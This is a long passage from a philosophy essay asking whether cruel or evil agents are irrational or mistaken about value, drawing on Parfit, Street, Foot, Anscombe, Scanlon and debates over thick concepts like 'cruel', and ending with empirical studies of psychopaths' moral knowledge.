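Sharon Street, who accepts that an ideally coherent Caligula has reason to torture people, also defended the man who ignores future Tuesdays. The philosopher Richard Chappell summarised and answered her in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Street distinguishes two ways of imagining the man. In one, his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he looks forward calmly to the operation, and on Tuesday he is desperate to cancel it. He is then at war with himself, and a critic can object to what the Monday man does to the Tuesday man without claiming that pain is bad whatever anyone wants. (Parfit's description fits this version, because his man cares about Tuesday's pains in the normal way once Tuesday arrives.)

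In the other version, the man, whom Street calls Indy, doesn't mind Tuesday's pain even on Tuesday. He feels the knife but stays calm, like a monk who has learned to detach himself from the heat of burning coals. Perhaps Indy doesn't really suffer on Tuesdays, in which case it makes good sense for him to have his operations on that day.

Chappell objects that Indy is no longer indifferent to Tuesdays as such. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding the pain. Chappell therefore has Indy choose between a machine making him suffer intensely on Tuesday while convincing him that it is Wednesday, and the machine making him suffer moderately on Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about Tuesday's suffering after all. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems to Chappell as irrational as Parfit's man did.

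This restores the example, but Street can reply, as she did about Caligula, that we still find it hard to imagine a mind that truly doesn't care. The two cases also differ in a way that matters for Karl. The Tuesday man, who arranges agony for himself, strikes people as mad, whereas Caligula strikes them as wicked. Someone who is sure that the Tuesday man is irrational could still doubt whether Caligula is.

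### The argument from agony

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit made the argument without the calendar. He imagined knowing that some event would cause him agony, and having no desire to avoid it even after fully informed and careful thought. Nor would the agony frustrate anything else that he wanted. His argument then runs as follows:

1. If all reasons depend on what people want, or would want after such thought, a person in this position has no reason to avoid the agony.
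2. Everyone has a reason to avoid future agony.
3. Therefore, not all reasons depend on what people want.

In *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* (2011), David Sobel notes that Parfit had three arguments against desire-based theories and called only the one about agony decisive. Sobel explains why it is stronger than the traditional complaint that these theories give an amoral person no reason to be moral. Many defenders of the theories accept that consequence, but it is much harder to accept that someone might have no reason to avoid agony.

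Sobel nevertheless thinks the argument fails, and he starts his objection from Parfit's own account of pain. Parfit thought that pain is bad because the person dislikes the sensation, that no sensation is bad in itself, and that nobody has reasons for liking or disliking sensations. Sobel replies that an intense dislike looks very much like a desire. If it is one, a desire-based theory can explain why agony matters. It would even be the kind of desire that defenders of such a theory should trust most, because nobody is better informed about a sensation than the person having it.

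Parfit insisted that dislikes are not desires, because people can want to avoid a future pain but can only dislike a pain they are having now. Sobel answers that this shows at most that dislikes differ from some desires, so they could still be desires of another kind.

Timing is also a problem, because the person doesn't yet have the dislike. Parfit held that a desire-based theory can count only what someone wants now, or would want now after informed deliberation. According to *Parfit, Derek* (2012), a reader's notes on the chapter, Parfit thought the theory's defenders couldn't say that a rational person would care today about what he will dislike tomorrow, because these theories may appeal only to how well someone deliberates. Sobel, who wants to defend such theories, finds this definition surprisingly narrow. A theory that let future desires count now would still base every reason on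 somebody's attitudes.

Even if Parfit is right that Karl has a reason to avoid his own agony whatever he wants, Karl's victims are the ones who will be in agony. The argument needs a further step to show that he has a reason to care about their pain. Nagel tried to supply one in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He observed that a person in severe pain can set aside the fact that the pain is his, and it will seem no less dreadful. The pain itself seems to be bad, whoever feels it. If so, its badness gives everyone a reason to want it to stop.

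Karl may reply that pain is bad for whoever has it and that there is nothing more to say. A malicious man will agree with Nagel that agony is dreadful, which is why he wants his enemy to feel it. He may understand how bad it is better than most people do. If he is mistaken about value, his mistake is about what the badness of agony gives him reason to do.

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Street raises a more general objection to independent facts about value. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. If this influence had nothing to do with the facts about value, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our values matched them. The alternative is that our ancestors survived because they could detect those facts. But a simpler explanation for why parents value their children's lives is that parents who did so left more descendants.

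Defenders of independent values reply that natural selection didn't prepare anyone for advanced mathematics either, and people can discover truths that were no use to their ancestors. But selection may have given people some of their hostility to strangers as well as their sympathy. If a critic tells Karl that sympathy reveals what matters and hatred conceals it, the critic needs a reason to trust sympathy and not hatred.

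### Radios, promises and wolves

The American philosopher Warren Quinn asked why wanting something should give anyone a reason to get it. In *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), he imagined being in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he finds switched off. He doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn thought this state gives him no reason to turn on even one radio. Yet the state counts as a desire if, as some Humeans hold, a desire is only a disposition to bring something about.

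Quinn concluded that a desire makes an action sensible only if the person sees something good in what he wants. A Humean may answer that real desires involve more than a disposition. People take pleasure in the thought of what they want and are disappointed if they don't get it. We could imagine that the radio man has these feelings too, so that he longs for the radios to be on and grieves over the silent ones. He would still be very odd, but it would be less clear that he has no reason to turn them on.

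The example helps answer the Nazi who says only that he feels like doing what he does. Putnam called his conduct arbitrary, but ordering pistachio ice cream on a whim seems equally arbitrary. Quinn can explain the difference. Someone who orders the ice cream expects to enjoy it, which is something good about ordering it. The Nazi has named nothing good about killing, though he could add that he expects to enjoy it.

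Quinn also asked why practical rationality should matter so much to us if it can serve shameful ends as well as decent ones. Philippa Foot, who had once denied that a villain must be inconsistent, built much of her later view on this question. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she argued that philosophers were wrong to decide first what practical rationality is, usually in terms of desires or self-interest, and then ask whether moral action could meet that standard. She held that nobody can say what good practical reasoning is without already having some idea of what it is for a human being to act well.

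Foot's case relies on a comparison with prudence. If a man ruins his health for something trivial, we call him foolish without first checking whether he cares about his future. His own good can therefore give him a reason regardless of what he wants now. Once we accept this, it is less mysterious that another person's good, or a promise, could give him one too. Foot took an example from the memoirs of the Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin. The explorer Nikolai Miklouho-Maclay had promised a servant never to photograph him. One day the servant was asleep and would never have known, but Miklouho-Maclay kept his word. On Foot's view he reasoned well, although breaking the promise would have suited him.

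Foot explained why promises and other people's needs count by looking at how a species lives. Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that eats its share but never joins the hunt is defective. Human beings depend on trust and on each other's help, so a person who gives no weight to promises or other people's needs has a defective will. In Foot's view, this is a defect in the person's practical reasoning and not only in their feelings.

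John McDowell raised a difficulty by imagining a wolf that acquires reason. The wolf could understand that wolves need to hunt together and still ask why it should join in when the others will do the work. Foot could reply that the wolf assumes without argument that only its own advantage gives it reasons. That reply is fair, but the wolf's question is also legitimate, and more facts about wolves won't answer it.

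Human history makes the difficulty worse. People have often been loyal to their own group and merciless to neighboring ones. Karl may keep his promises to his comrades and nurse them when they are ill. If Foot says that this loyalty belongs to a good human life and the massacres don't, she is selecting among things humans characteristically do. She may select correctly, but she seems to rely on a judgment that cruelty is bad rather than on a description of the species.

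### Seeing something as good

If there are facts about value, Karl is mistaken about them only if he has some view of the value of what he wants. One of the oldest arguments that everybody has such a view appears in Plato's *Meno* (77–78). Meno says that some people desire bad things, and that some of them know the things are bad. Socrates asks whether these people think that bad things benefit the person who gets them. If they do, he argues, they don't know that the things are bad. If they know that the things will harm them, they know that they will be miserable, and nobody wants to be miserable. Meno concedes that nobody desires what is bad.

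This argument covers only things that are bad for the person who gets them. A tyrant who wants to exterminate a rival family expects the family to suffer, not himself. To show that he is mistaken about his own good, Socrates needs the claim that wrongdoing harms the wrongdoer, which he defends in Plato's *Gorgias*. His opponent Polus mentions Archelaus, who murdered his way to the throne of Macedon and seemed to be thriving. Socrates maintains that Archelaus is wretched anyway. Most people have found this hard to believe, and Karl, who is winning, will too.

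Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* gives a different argument that doesn't depend on self-interest. She suggested telling someone "I want a saucer of mud". He will ask what it is for. If told it isn't for anything, he will try to find out what is attractive about it. Perhaps the mud is a symbol of something, or has a delightful smell. If every suggestion is wrong and the speaker repeats that he merely wants it, the listener will no longer understand him. Anscombe concluded that people can want only what they see as good in some way.

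She meant this to allow for very bad people. In one of her examples, some Nazis who are trapped and certain to die find themselves near a compound full of Jewish children, and they begin to set up a mortar to kill the children. Asked why, they answer that it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour exterminating Jews. Anscombe thought that this answer ends the questions about their purpose. It is horrifying, but it explains what they see in the killing, whereas nobody could explain what there was to see in the mud.

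Anscombe treated Satan's cry in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, "Evil be thou my good", the same way. A listener can ask what is good about something being bad. Satan might answer that goodness is slavish and inglorious, and that choosing evil keeps his will free and unsubmissive. Freedom is a real good, so we can understand him. Satan also gives a more practical answer in the poem's next lines, where he expects evil to win him at least half of God's empire.

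### People who seem to want the bad

In *Desiring the Bad* (1979), the American philosopher Michael Stocker argued against the guise of the good, the claim that we see whatever we want as good. He pointed out that people who are tired, ill or in despair can see clearly that something is good without being attracted to it. This suggests that seeing value and being motivated are less closely connected than the claim implies. It doesn't refute the claim, though, because it concerns good things that people fail to want.

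Stocker's other cases are more damaging. He observed that people who are furious, jealous or rejected often want to harm somebody, and that the harm itself attracts them. A man whose lover has left him decides that if he can't have her, nobody will. It isn't obvious that he must see any good in this. People want things to go well for those they love and badly for those they hate, without needing to think that either would be good.

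David Velleman argued in *The Guise of the Good* (1992) that the claim rests on a mistake about what desires do. A small child can want its bottle long before it has any concept of something being worth wanting. A desire presents an outcome as something to be brought about, much as a belief presents something as true. But beliefs are also meant to be correct about what is true, and Velleman denied that desires are meant to be correct about what is good. He thought they aim only at what is attainable. He also objected that Anscombe's Satan is too soft, because he still loves the good and is merely confused about where to find it. Velleman thought a Satan who deserves the name would want evil because it is evil.

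In the *Confessions*, Augustine of Hippo described how he and some friends stripped a neighbour's pear tree one night when he was sixteen. They had better pears at home, and threw most of the stolen ones to the pigs. He wrote that he had loved the wickedness itself. But this explanation did not satisfy him, and he kept looking for something else that had attracted him. He decided that he had enjoyed a feeble imitation of God's freedom to do as he pleases, and added that he would never have done it alone. His account is therefore used both by people who think we can want evil for its own sake and by people who think we always want something that seems good to us.

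Spite is harder to explain as a mistake about value. Suppose a man has quarrelled with his neighbour, who loves her old elm. He pays a good deal for poison and kills the tree the night before he moves abroad, so he will never see her reaction. A defender of the guise of the good can say that he thinks she deserves it, that he thinks it will make them even, or that he expects to enjoy imagining her reaction. Any of these could be true, but if the defender insists that one of them must be, whatever the man himself says, it begins to look as if no behaviour could count against the claim.

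Defenders of this view have mostly answered objections by weakening it. Sergio Tenenbaum and others hold that to desire something is for it to appear good to us, which is different from believing that it is good. Two lines of equal length can look unequal even to someone who has measured them, and a drink can look good to a man who knows he shouldn't have it. Things might also appear good to a child who lacks the concept of goodness. Joseph Raz defended the claim only for what people do for a purpose, and allowed exceptions even among those actions. He could therefore set aside Rosalind Hursthouse's example of a woman who gouges the eyes out of a photograph of her enemy in a wave of hatred.

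### What the evil agent would have to believe

Suppose someone wants innocent people to suffer and wants this for its own sake. The value-based argument against him is short:

1. Whoever pursues something for its own sake takes it to be good.
2. The suffering of innocent people is not good.
3. Therefore, he has a false belief about value.

The conclusion follows only if "takes it to be good" means that he believes it is good in the same sense in which suffering is not good. The weaker versions of the guise of the good, which are easier to defend, don't require that belief. Anscombe requires only that the man see some good in what he does. He meets her requirement if he says that he will enjoy it, and he is probably right that he will.

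A critic could answer that pleasure in another person's agony has no value, even for the person who feels it. Aristotle held that pleasures take their value from the activities they accompany, so pleasure in a bad activity is bad. But Jeremy Bentham wrote that even the wretched pleasure a man takes in his enemy's pain is good, considered by itself. If Bentham was right, a torturer who sees something good in his work is right about that. He would be wrong only if he also thought his enjoyment was worth more than his victim's agony, and he may never have compared them.

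On another version of the view, an evil goal only has to appear good to the person who pursues it. If a man's enemy's suffering looks good to him and he believes that it is good, his belief is false. If he knows that it isn't good and pursues it anyway, he has no false belief about value. He is acting against his own judgment, like the woman who reads her novel when she thinks she should be working. Some people who commit crimes in a rage may be like this, but Karl isn't, because his actions agree with his judgments.

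So the argument works best against someone who has thought about what he is doing and concluded that it is worthwhile, as the trapped Nazis in Anscombe's example seem to have done. Loyalty to the end can be admirable in other settings, and they believe they are showing it by shelling children.

### False beliefs and irrational ones

Göring mistook a van Meegeren forgery for a Vermeer, but he may not have been irrational. A dealer had vouched for the picture, and van Meegeren's forgeries had already deceived leading experts. Whether a false belief is irrational depends on how the person formed it and what evidence he had.

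It is hard to say what evidence a person has for beliefs about value. In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987), the American philosopher Susan Wolf imagined JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. JoJo grows up admiring his father and learns to act like him. As an adult, he sends people to prison or torture whenever he feels like it, and he endorses this way of life when he reflects on it. Wolf doubted that JoJo is responsible for what he does, because his upbringing left him unable to see that it is wrong. If a belief is rational when it fits everything a person has been taught and everything that seems obvious to them, JoJo's belief that he may torture people could be rational. A critic who denies this has to say that his victims' screams were evidence against the belief, and that he failed to respond to that evidence.

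Scanlon uses the word "irrational" narrowly enough to avoid this problem. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he held that people are irrational in the clearest sense when their attitudes don't conform to their own judgments about reasons, as when someone keeps a belief that he thinks he has conclusive reason to give up. Someone who fails to see a good reason is making a mistake, possibly a very serious one, but he isn't irrational.

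By this standard, neither Karl nor JoJo is irrational, and neither is the man who ignores future Tuesdays, provided he really believes that Tuesday's pain doesn't matter. But the standard does count as irrational some figures whom people might not expect it to. Satan, for example, is irrational in Scanlon's sense if he thinks he has decisive reason to obey God and rebels anyway. He avoids this irrationality only if he has persuaded himself that God's commands give him no such reason.

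Scanlon did not intend this as a defence of cruel people. Williams gives the example of a husband who doesn't care how he treats his wife. Scanlon argued that calling this man cruel or inconsiderate already accuses him of a deficiency, because it means that he isn't moved by considerations that are in fact reasons. Williams would accept that the man is cruel or inconsiderate but reject Scanlon's account of what that implies. Both could still agree that the husband isn't irrational.

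Parfit used the word more widely. In *Rationality and Reasons* (2001), he wrote that reasons depend on the facts, while the rationality of what people want and do depends on their beliefs. On this view too, Lois isn't irrational to eat her fish, because she doesn't know about the salmonella. He thought that when people know the relevant facts, the most rational thing for them to do is what they have most reason to do.

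Parfit must have meant factual beliefs, such as beliefs about salmonella. If beliefs about value counted too, Karl could make his massacres rational by believing that they were valuable enough. Karl knows that his victims are in agony. On this reading, if their agony gives him decisive reason to stop, he is irrational not to, however sincerely he believes that it doesn't matter.

Parfit's standard is more lenient towards some people who are wrong about the facts. The town councillor who thinks that a minority is poisoning the wells has an irrational belief, given the test results he has read. But if the belief were true, it would give him a reason to protect the water, so his desire to protect it can be rational. It would not give him a reason to kill the children of the people he suspects. So even if the conspiracy that a persecutor cites were real, it would usually give him far too little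 reason for what he wants to do.

The answer then depends on how strong the reasons are. In 1984, Parfit left open whether a person with no concern for others must be irrational. In *On What Matters*, he held that when morality and self-interest conflict, people often have sufficient reason to act either way. However, he denied that anyone would have sufficient reason to spare himself a minute of discomfort rather than save a million people from death or agony. This is nearly the opposite of Hume's claim about the scratched finger.

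### The three men who burned the village

The argument from false belief fits the ideologue best. He thinks that his nation's greatness is worth the villagers' lives, and if it isn't, he has a false belief about value that leads directly to the killing. He also gives reasons and claims that his values are correct, so he can't dismiss criticism of them as irrelevant. But he responds to the reasons he accepts, so he is irrational only if we use the word as Parfit did, or if he has ignored evidence that he was wrong.

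The mine owner wants the ore, which is worth something, and doesn't think the villagers' deaths are good. The guise of the good is about what people pursue, and he only tolerates the deaths. If he has never asked himself whether a mine is worth a village, he may have no false belief about it. The claim that other people's agony gives everyone reasons applies to him without any theory of desire. Foot would say that he reasons badly because he doesn't take the villagers into account, and Parfit would call him irrational if he knows what the fire will do to them and has decisive reason not to start it.

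The malicious man is the hardest to accuse of a mistake about value, as Putnam also found. If he simply enjoys the villagers' suffering and claims nothing more for it, he may not be mistaken about its value to him. But people who hate usually claim that their enemies deserve to suffer, and that belief can be false. A critic could point out, for example, that the village's four-year-olds had done nothing to deserve it.

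## Whether a cruel agent can describe people accurately

The Nazi who makes no excuses is a problem for Putnam's argument because he seems to describe his prisoners as accurately as his critics do. Putnam could answer that the Nazi only repeats other people's words and doesn't see what those people see. Whether that answer works depends on what it takes to use a thick concept such as "cruel" or "considerate" correctly, which philosophers have argued about since the mid-twentieth century.

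### Splitting "cruel" in two

Suppose a parent asks what her child's new teacher is like, and a friend says he is very cruel. As Putnam points out, the friend has criticised him both as a teacher and as a man, and can't add that he is a good man without explaining herself. But a historian can write that a king was exceptionally cruel, or that a regime's cruelties provoked a rebellion, mainly to explain what happened.

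Charles Stevenson and R. M. Hare thought that such words have two separable parts. According to *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument*, they held that someone who applies a thick term to a thing says that it has certain descriptive qualities and expresses approval or disapproval of it for having them. This two-component theory fits some insults well. "Kraut" means "German" and adds contempt, so anyone who doesn't feel the contempt can say "German" instead. According to the theory, "cruel" works the same way, but its descriptive part is more complicated.

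If that is right, Karl can describe his prisoners as his critics do without sharing their disapproval. Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Faerna (2008), in *Moral Disagreement and the "Fact/Value Entanglement"*, stresses that Stevenson thought moral disputes usually involve both, so that settling the facts often helps. But people can agree in all their beliefs and still differ in attitude, as Karl and his critics would in this case.

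Hare supported his view with a story about two schoolboys. One spat in the face of the other, who hit him. When the teacher said that this was rude, the boy who had thrown the punch grinned and admitted to his opponent that it was. Hare took the grin to show that someone can accept that an act is rude without thinking any worse of it. Putnam replies that the boy may have meant that it is sometimes right to be rude to people who deserve it. This is worth saying only because rudeness counts against an act, so there would be no point in saying that it is sometimes right to go to a restaurant.

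Putnam's main objection is that nobody can state the descriptive part of "cruel" without using "cruel" or a synonym. Hare had suggested something like "causing deep suffering". But before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain and were not usually being cruel. And a man who sets out to debauch a gifted young woman so that she never fulfils her talent can be extremely cruel even if she feels no obvious pain. Putnam adds that "suffering" and "deep" aren't neutral words either.

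This shows that "cruel" is hard to define, but so are most words. Millgram (1995), in *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction*, remarks that people generally introduce a new word only when the old ones won't do, so we should expect most words to resist definition in terms of others. Philosophers have also had great trouble defining "horse", and nobody blames that on an evaluation in the word. Putnam needs a reason to think that the evaluation in "cruel" prevents a definition.

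### The outsider and the next case

John McDowell argued that the descriptive part of a word for a virtue can't be separated from the evaluative part. He imagined a community with its own conception of some virtue. If the two parts could be separated, he argued, an outsider could learn which actions the community's word applies to, and predict how they would use it in new cases, without even trying to understand why they admire those actions. McDowell thought an outsider could not do this.

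Suppose a visitor who doesn't understand why anyone cares about other people's comfort joins an office. She tries to learn the word "considerate" by listing the people her colleagues apply it to. Her list includes a woman who asks before opening the window, a man who warns the others before he drills, and a manager who tells the new clerk in advance that he will have to introduce himself. The visitor concludes that considerate people tell others in advance about anything that will affect them.

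Then a man comes back to work after his father's funeral, and a colleague takes his difficult phone calls for the day without telling him. The office calls her considerate, although the visitor's rule implies the opposite, so the visitor adds an exception for bereavement. A week later the same colleague does the same thing for another bereaved man, and this time people call it high-handed, because he was proud of handling those clients and wanted to be busy. The visitor can add another exception, but only after getting this case wrong. The others in the office don't need a list of exceptions because they ask themselves what the man would want and why it would matter to him.

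The number of such cases seems unlimited. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen quotes the philosopher Simon Kirchin's example of a child who badly wants some chocolate. Refusing to share it with her might be cruel, but it might be kind if her teeth are at risk. If somebody has also just hurt her feelings, it might be kinder to share it after all.

McDowell's conclusion is narrower than the one Putnam needs. The visitor fails because she never tries to make sense of her colleagues' concern, and McDowell said that an outsider need not share it. Bernard Williams, who used the same argument, agreed that an observer can anticipate how people will use such a word without holding their values, provided he grasps in imagination what the word is for. So the argument applies to someone who has no idea why people value consideration, but Karl may understand this perfectly well.

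A stronger view of McDowell's would exclude Karl too. According to Millgram, McDowell held in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that no set of rules can capture what virtue requires, and that anyone who sees a situation exactly as a kind person does will act kindly. If someone seems to see it that way and still acts badly, a contrary desire has clouded his view. It would follow that Karl, who is never tempted to spare anyone, can't see what a kind person sees.

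Millgram objects that if mastering a concept guaranteed that a person acted well, we would have no reason to believe that anyone had ever mastered one. He contrasts McDowell's virtue concepts with the concept of a winner. A judge who sees who came first has a reason to give her the prize. But if he learns that the mafia has chosen someone else, he may prudently give that person the prize without being confused about who won. McDowell could say that kindness is different from winning a race, but to use this against Karl he would have to show that someone who ignores kindness always sees less of it.

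### Can the neutral part stand alone?

Simon Blackburn, who defends a theory in the tradition of Stevenson and Hare, denies that bad people must misunderstand moral words. People apply standards to decide which moral quality an action has, given the facts about it, and no analysis of concepts can prove those standards correct. Väyrynen quotes Blackburn as saying that "bad people moralize badly, but need not be confused". According to *Sensibility Theory and Conservative Complacency* (2005), Blackburn classes moral judgments with desires, as states that express how a person would like things to be. So when Karl calls his conduct cruel and has nothing against it, Blackburn can say that Karl isn't making the judgment his critics make, though Karl may still have every fact right.

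Hare suggested that people who want only the descriptive part of a word can say it in a neutral tone or put quotation marks around it. They can then call an action "courageous" without praising it. One worry is that the neutral word depends on the ordinary one. Millgram points out that one word can depend on another in two ways. "Debugging" comes from "bug", but a programmer can learn what debugging is without thinking about insects. It is harder to see how anyone could understand "hat-rack" without understanding "hat".

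If the neutral "cruel" is like "debugging", Karl can use it without relying on the ordinary concept of cruelty. If it is like "hat-rack", he has to understand what other people mean by "cruel", but he still needn't object to cruelty, just as a man who hates hats and never wears one can recognise a hat-rack.

Millgram also doubts that much would follow even if people did have to share an outlook to notice certain facts. He points out that nobody could notice any facts without a liver, and this doesn't blur the distinction between facts and livers. He argues only that nobody has refuted the distinction between facts and values just by pointing to words like "cruel", and he thinks other arguments may refute it.

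Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From Thick to Thin*, accept McDowell's premise that people can't tell which actions a word like "courageous" applies to without making evaluations. They deny that this makes the word impossible to analyse. They suggest that in some cases the description is incomplete and an evaluation fills the gap. Someone who calls a distribution "just" is saying that it is good because of something about how it shares things out, but the word doesn't specify what. Two people can have the same concept of justice and disagree about what satisfies it, if one thinks that shares should be equal and the other that they should depend on merit.

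Other descriptions include a further evaluation. The Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous, but a man who resists a robber demanding "a nickel or your life" is foolhardy. On Elstein and Hurka's analysis, a courageous person accepts harm for something good enough to outweigh it. We can't distinguish the Spartans from the man with the nickel unless we judge that what the Spartans were defending was worth dying for.

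They analyse cruelty as causing some evil out of either a desire for it or indifference to it. This analysis deals with both of Putnam's examples. The surgeons neither wanted their patients to be in pain nor were indifferent to it, and the young woman loses something of great value even if she feels no pain.

On this analysis, Karl's ability to recognise cruelty depends on what kind of evil goal he has. The malicious man who burned the village has to know what is bad for the villagers, because that is what he wants to do to them. If "evil" in the analysis means what is bad for the victim, he is well placed to judge which acts are cruel. The ideologue is more likely to get it wrong. If he has persuaded himself that a prisoner's life is worth nothing even to her, he won't think that killing her does her any evil, and he may sincerely deny that he is cruel. His values have then distorted his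 description of his actions, as Putnam said they would.

The Finnish philosopher Pekka Väyrynen goes further than Elstein and Hurka and denies that the evaluation is part of the meaning of these words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* reconstructs a dispute about rudeness that shows the appeal of this view. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that if a man accepts that some behaviour causes offence by showing a lack of respect, he can't consistently deny that it is rude, and that to call it rude is to condemn it. By the same reasoning, someone who accepts that a dance is an overt sexual display would have to call it lewd and condemn it. Yet many people accept that description and see nothing wrong with the dance. They avoid the word "lewd" because they reject the sexual morality that usually goes with it, though they know which dances other people would call lewd.

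*Thick Concepts and Underdetermination* defends Väyrynen's explanation that people normally use words like "cruel" to convey an evaluation that isn't part of the words' meaning. If he is right, Karl doesn't misuse "cruel" when he applies it to himself without regret. He would mislead listeners who assumed he disapproved of his own cruelty, but he could correct them by saying he doesn't.

Väyrynen also thinks McDowell's outsider example shows less than people suppose. It is equally hard to say what painful experiences have in common without using the concept of pain, yet "painful" isn't an evaluative word. He thinks some concepts biologists use to classify bodily structures are similar, because a structure can keep its role in an animal's development while its underlying genes and cells change. The visitor in the office may be failing simply because she is trying to learn the word "considerate"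 without acquiring the concept. She needs the concept, but it doesn't follow that she needs to approve of considerate people.

Defenders of McDowell can reply that "considerate" differs from "painful" because nobody acquires the concept of being considerate without seeing why people value it. That may be true, but seeing why others value something is not the same as valuing it, and Karl's case depends on this difference.

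### Predicting, applying and being guided

People who argue about whether Karl understands "cruel" may have different abilities in mind. One is predicting which acts other people will call cruel. Another is judging for himself whether an act is cruel, including one that nobody has discussed. A third is not doing something because it is cruel.

To describe people accurately, Karl has to be able to apply the word himself, not just predict how others will apply it. Suppose the obtuse community in Putnam's example agreed that the father who teases his child was only toughening the boy up. An observer who predicted their verdict perfectly would have learned a lot about them but might still have missed what was happening to the boy. Similarly, the teacher in Millgram's example knows what his pupils call him but has no idea that the name is an insult.

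It seems that a cruel agent can judge what is good without letting that judgment guide him, just as a doctor who smokes forty cigarettes a day can describe exactly what tobacco does to the lungs. Putnam quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's remark that we use value judgments partly to notice when our own motives fall short. If nobody could judge a thing good without wanting it, the tired and despairing people Stocker describes couldn't notice that anything was wrong with them.

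Such people have usually cared before and will probably care again. Karl may never have cared, so it is less obvious that he could have learned to apply the word "cruel". Putnam's condition is that a person must once have shared the outlook behind the concept, and Karl might meet it if he was a kind boy. He might also have learned what cruelty is by being its victim. A child whose father torments him soon knows the difference between a careless blow and a cruel one, and he can know it before he has ever felt sorry for anyone else.

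An interrogator is a better test case than a man who only talks about cruelty. Suppose his prisoner won't give him names. He notices that threats don't move her but she is ashamed of having left her younger sister behind when she fled. He lets her write to her sister every week. After two months he puts all the unposted letters on the table and tells her that her sister has been in the next building the whole time and thinks she has been forgotten.

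The interrogator worked out that this would be cruel without being given a list of cruel acts, because he understood what the letters meant to her. He therefore extended a concept to a new case, which the visitor in the office couldn't do. He may have done it better than a kind person would, since a kind person would never have thought of this act. The visitor failed because she had no interest in what connects considerate acts, whereas the interrogator has a strong interest in what connects cruel ones. He uses his knowledge to cause the suffering that a kind person would use it to prevent.

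A torturer's success shows that he is accurate about what he needed to know, but he may be wrong about the rest. He may see that his prisoner loves her sister and yet wrongly believe that she hid fugitives only to feel important. Similarly, a swindler who thinks that everyone will act dishonestly for enough money can make a good living from the people who will and never understand the others. Frightened people also tell a torturer what they think he wants to hear, so he may have fewer chances than most people to discover his mistakes.

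However, neither man has to become kinder to correct these mistakes. If the swindler goes to prison because he tried to bribe an honest auditor, he has learned something about honesty and may choose his next auditor more carefully. He might come to admire the honest auditor, but he can correct his mistake without admiring her.

The mine owner has a different weakness, which is that he has no reason to learn anything about the villagers except whether they will be in his way. Everything he says about them may be true, but it will leave out nearly everything that matters, so Putnam can fairly call it inadequate. The interrogator and the Nazi who makes no excuses, however, still have the concepts they need to describe people, even though they no longer act on them.

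Even if Putnam is right about how facts and values are connected, his view may not help much with Karl. Faerna compares it with Stevenson's and finds it hard to say what difference Putnam's view makes when two people share no standards of justification. Both views give reason a large role in moral disputes, and both seem to reach the limit of what reason can settle at about the same point. Putnam would answer that people can always keep inquiring together, but the interrogator doesn't want to inquire into anything with his prisoner.

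### What psychopaths know

Philosophers often cite psychopaths as real examples of people who know right from wrong and don't care. Researchers usually assess psychopathy with a checklist devised by the psychologist Robert Hare (not the philosopher R. M. Hare). An assessor scores a person 0, 1 or 2 on each of twenty items, for a maximum of 40. The items include callousness, lack of remorse, lying and impulsiveness.

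James Blair (1995), in *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality*, tested whether psychopaths distinguish moral rules from conventions. Even young children usually say that hitting another child would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would not. Blair told stories about both kinds of misbehaviour to ten psychopaths and ten other men in British secure hospitals. The other men drew the usual distinction, and the psychopaths mostly didn't. When Blair asked why an act was wrong, the psychopaths were also less likely to mention the victim's pain or welfare.

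This seems to support the view that people without moral concern don't really understand moral words. But Blair had expected the psychopaths to treat hitting as wrong only because it broke a rule, and they made the opposite mistake by saying that talking in class would be wrong even with the teacher's permission. Blair suggested that they may have wanted to show how well they had learned the rules, which is understandable in men who hope for release.

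In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) tried to keep prisoners from making a good impression by condemning everything. They gave 109 prisoners a mixed list of acts and told them that half would be wrong even without a rule against them. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners sorted the acts, though some components of the score did, and so did IQ. The researchers found too little evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong, which does not mean they showed that psychopaths can.

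Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) drew a bolder conclusion in the title of their paper, *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care*. They gave 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy non-offenders moral dilemmas in which someone could prevent a greater harm by doing a lesser one. The psychopaths' answers followed the same pattern as everyone else's, and all the groups thought it less permissible to do the harm by direct physical contact than from a distance. But with only 14 psychopaths, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also measured only their judgments, not how much they cared.

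Larger samples suggest a small difference. In *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018) combined the results of earlier studies. Psychopathic traits correlated at about 0.16 with unusual choices in moral dilemmas and about 0.10 with poorer moral reasoning. Even the larger figure means that psychopathy accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in people's choices. Such a weak link would be surprising if moral concern were necessary for knowing which acts most people count as wrong.

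Some experiments have tested how well psychopaths read other people, which is closer to what the interrogator does. In *Psychopathy and Victim Selection* (2013), Book, Costello and Camilleri showed 47 prisoners short films of people walking and asked how vulnerable each person looked. Prisoners with higher psychopathy scores were better at picking out the people who had been victims. However, Dawel and colleagues (2012) combined 26 studies in *Not Just Fear and Sadness* and found that psychopathic people were somewhat worse than others at recognising emotions from faces and voices. The two results are compatible, since someone may be good at spotting an easy target but poor at recognising emotions.

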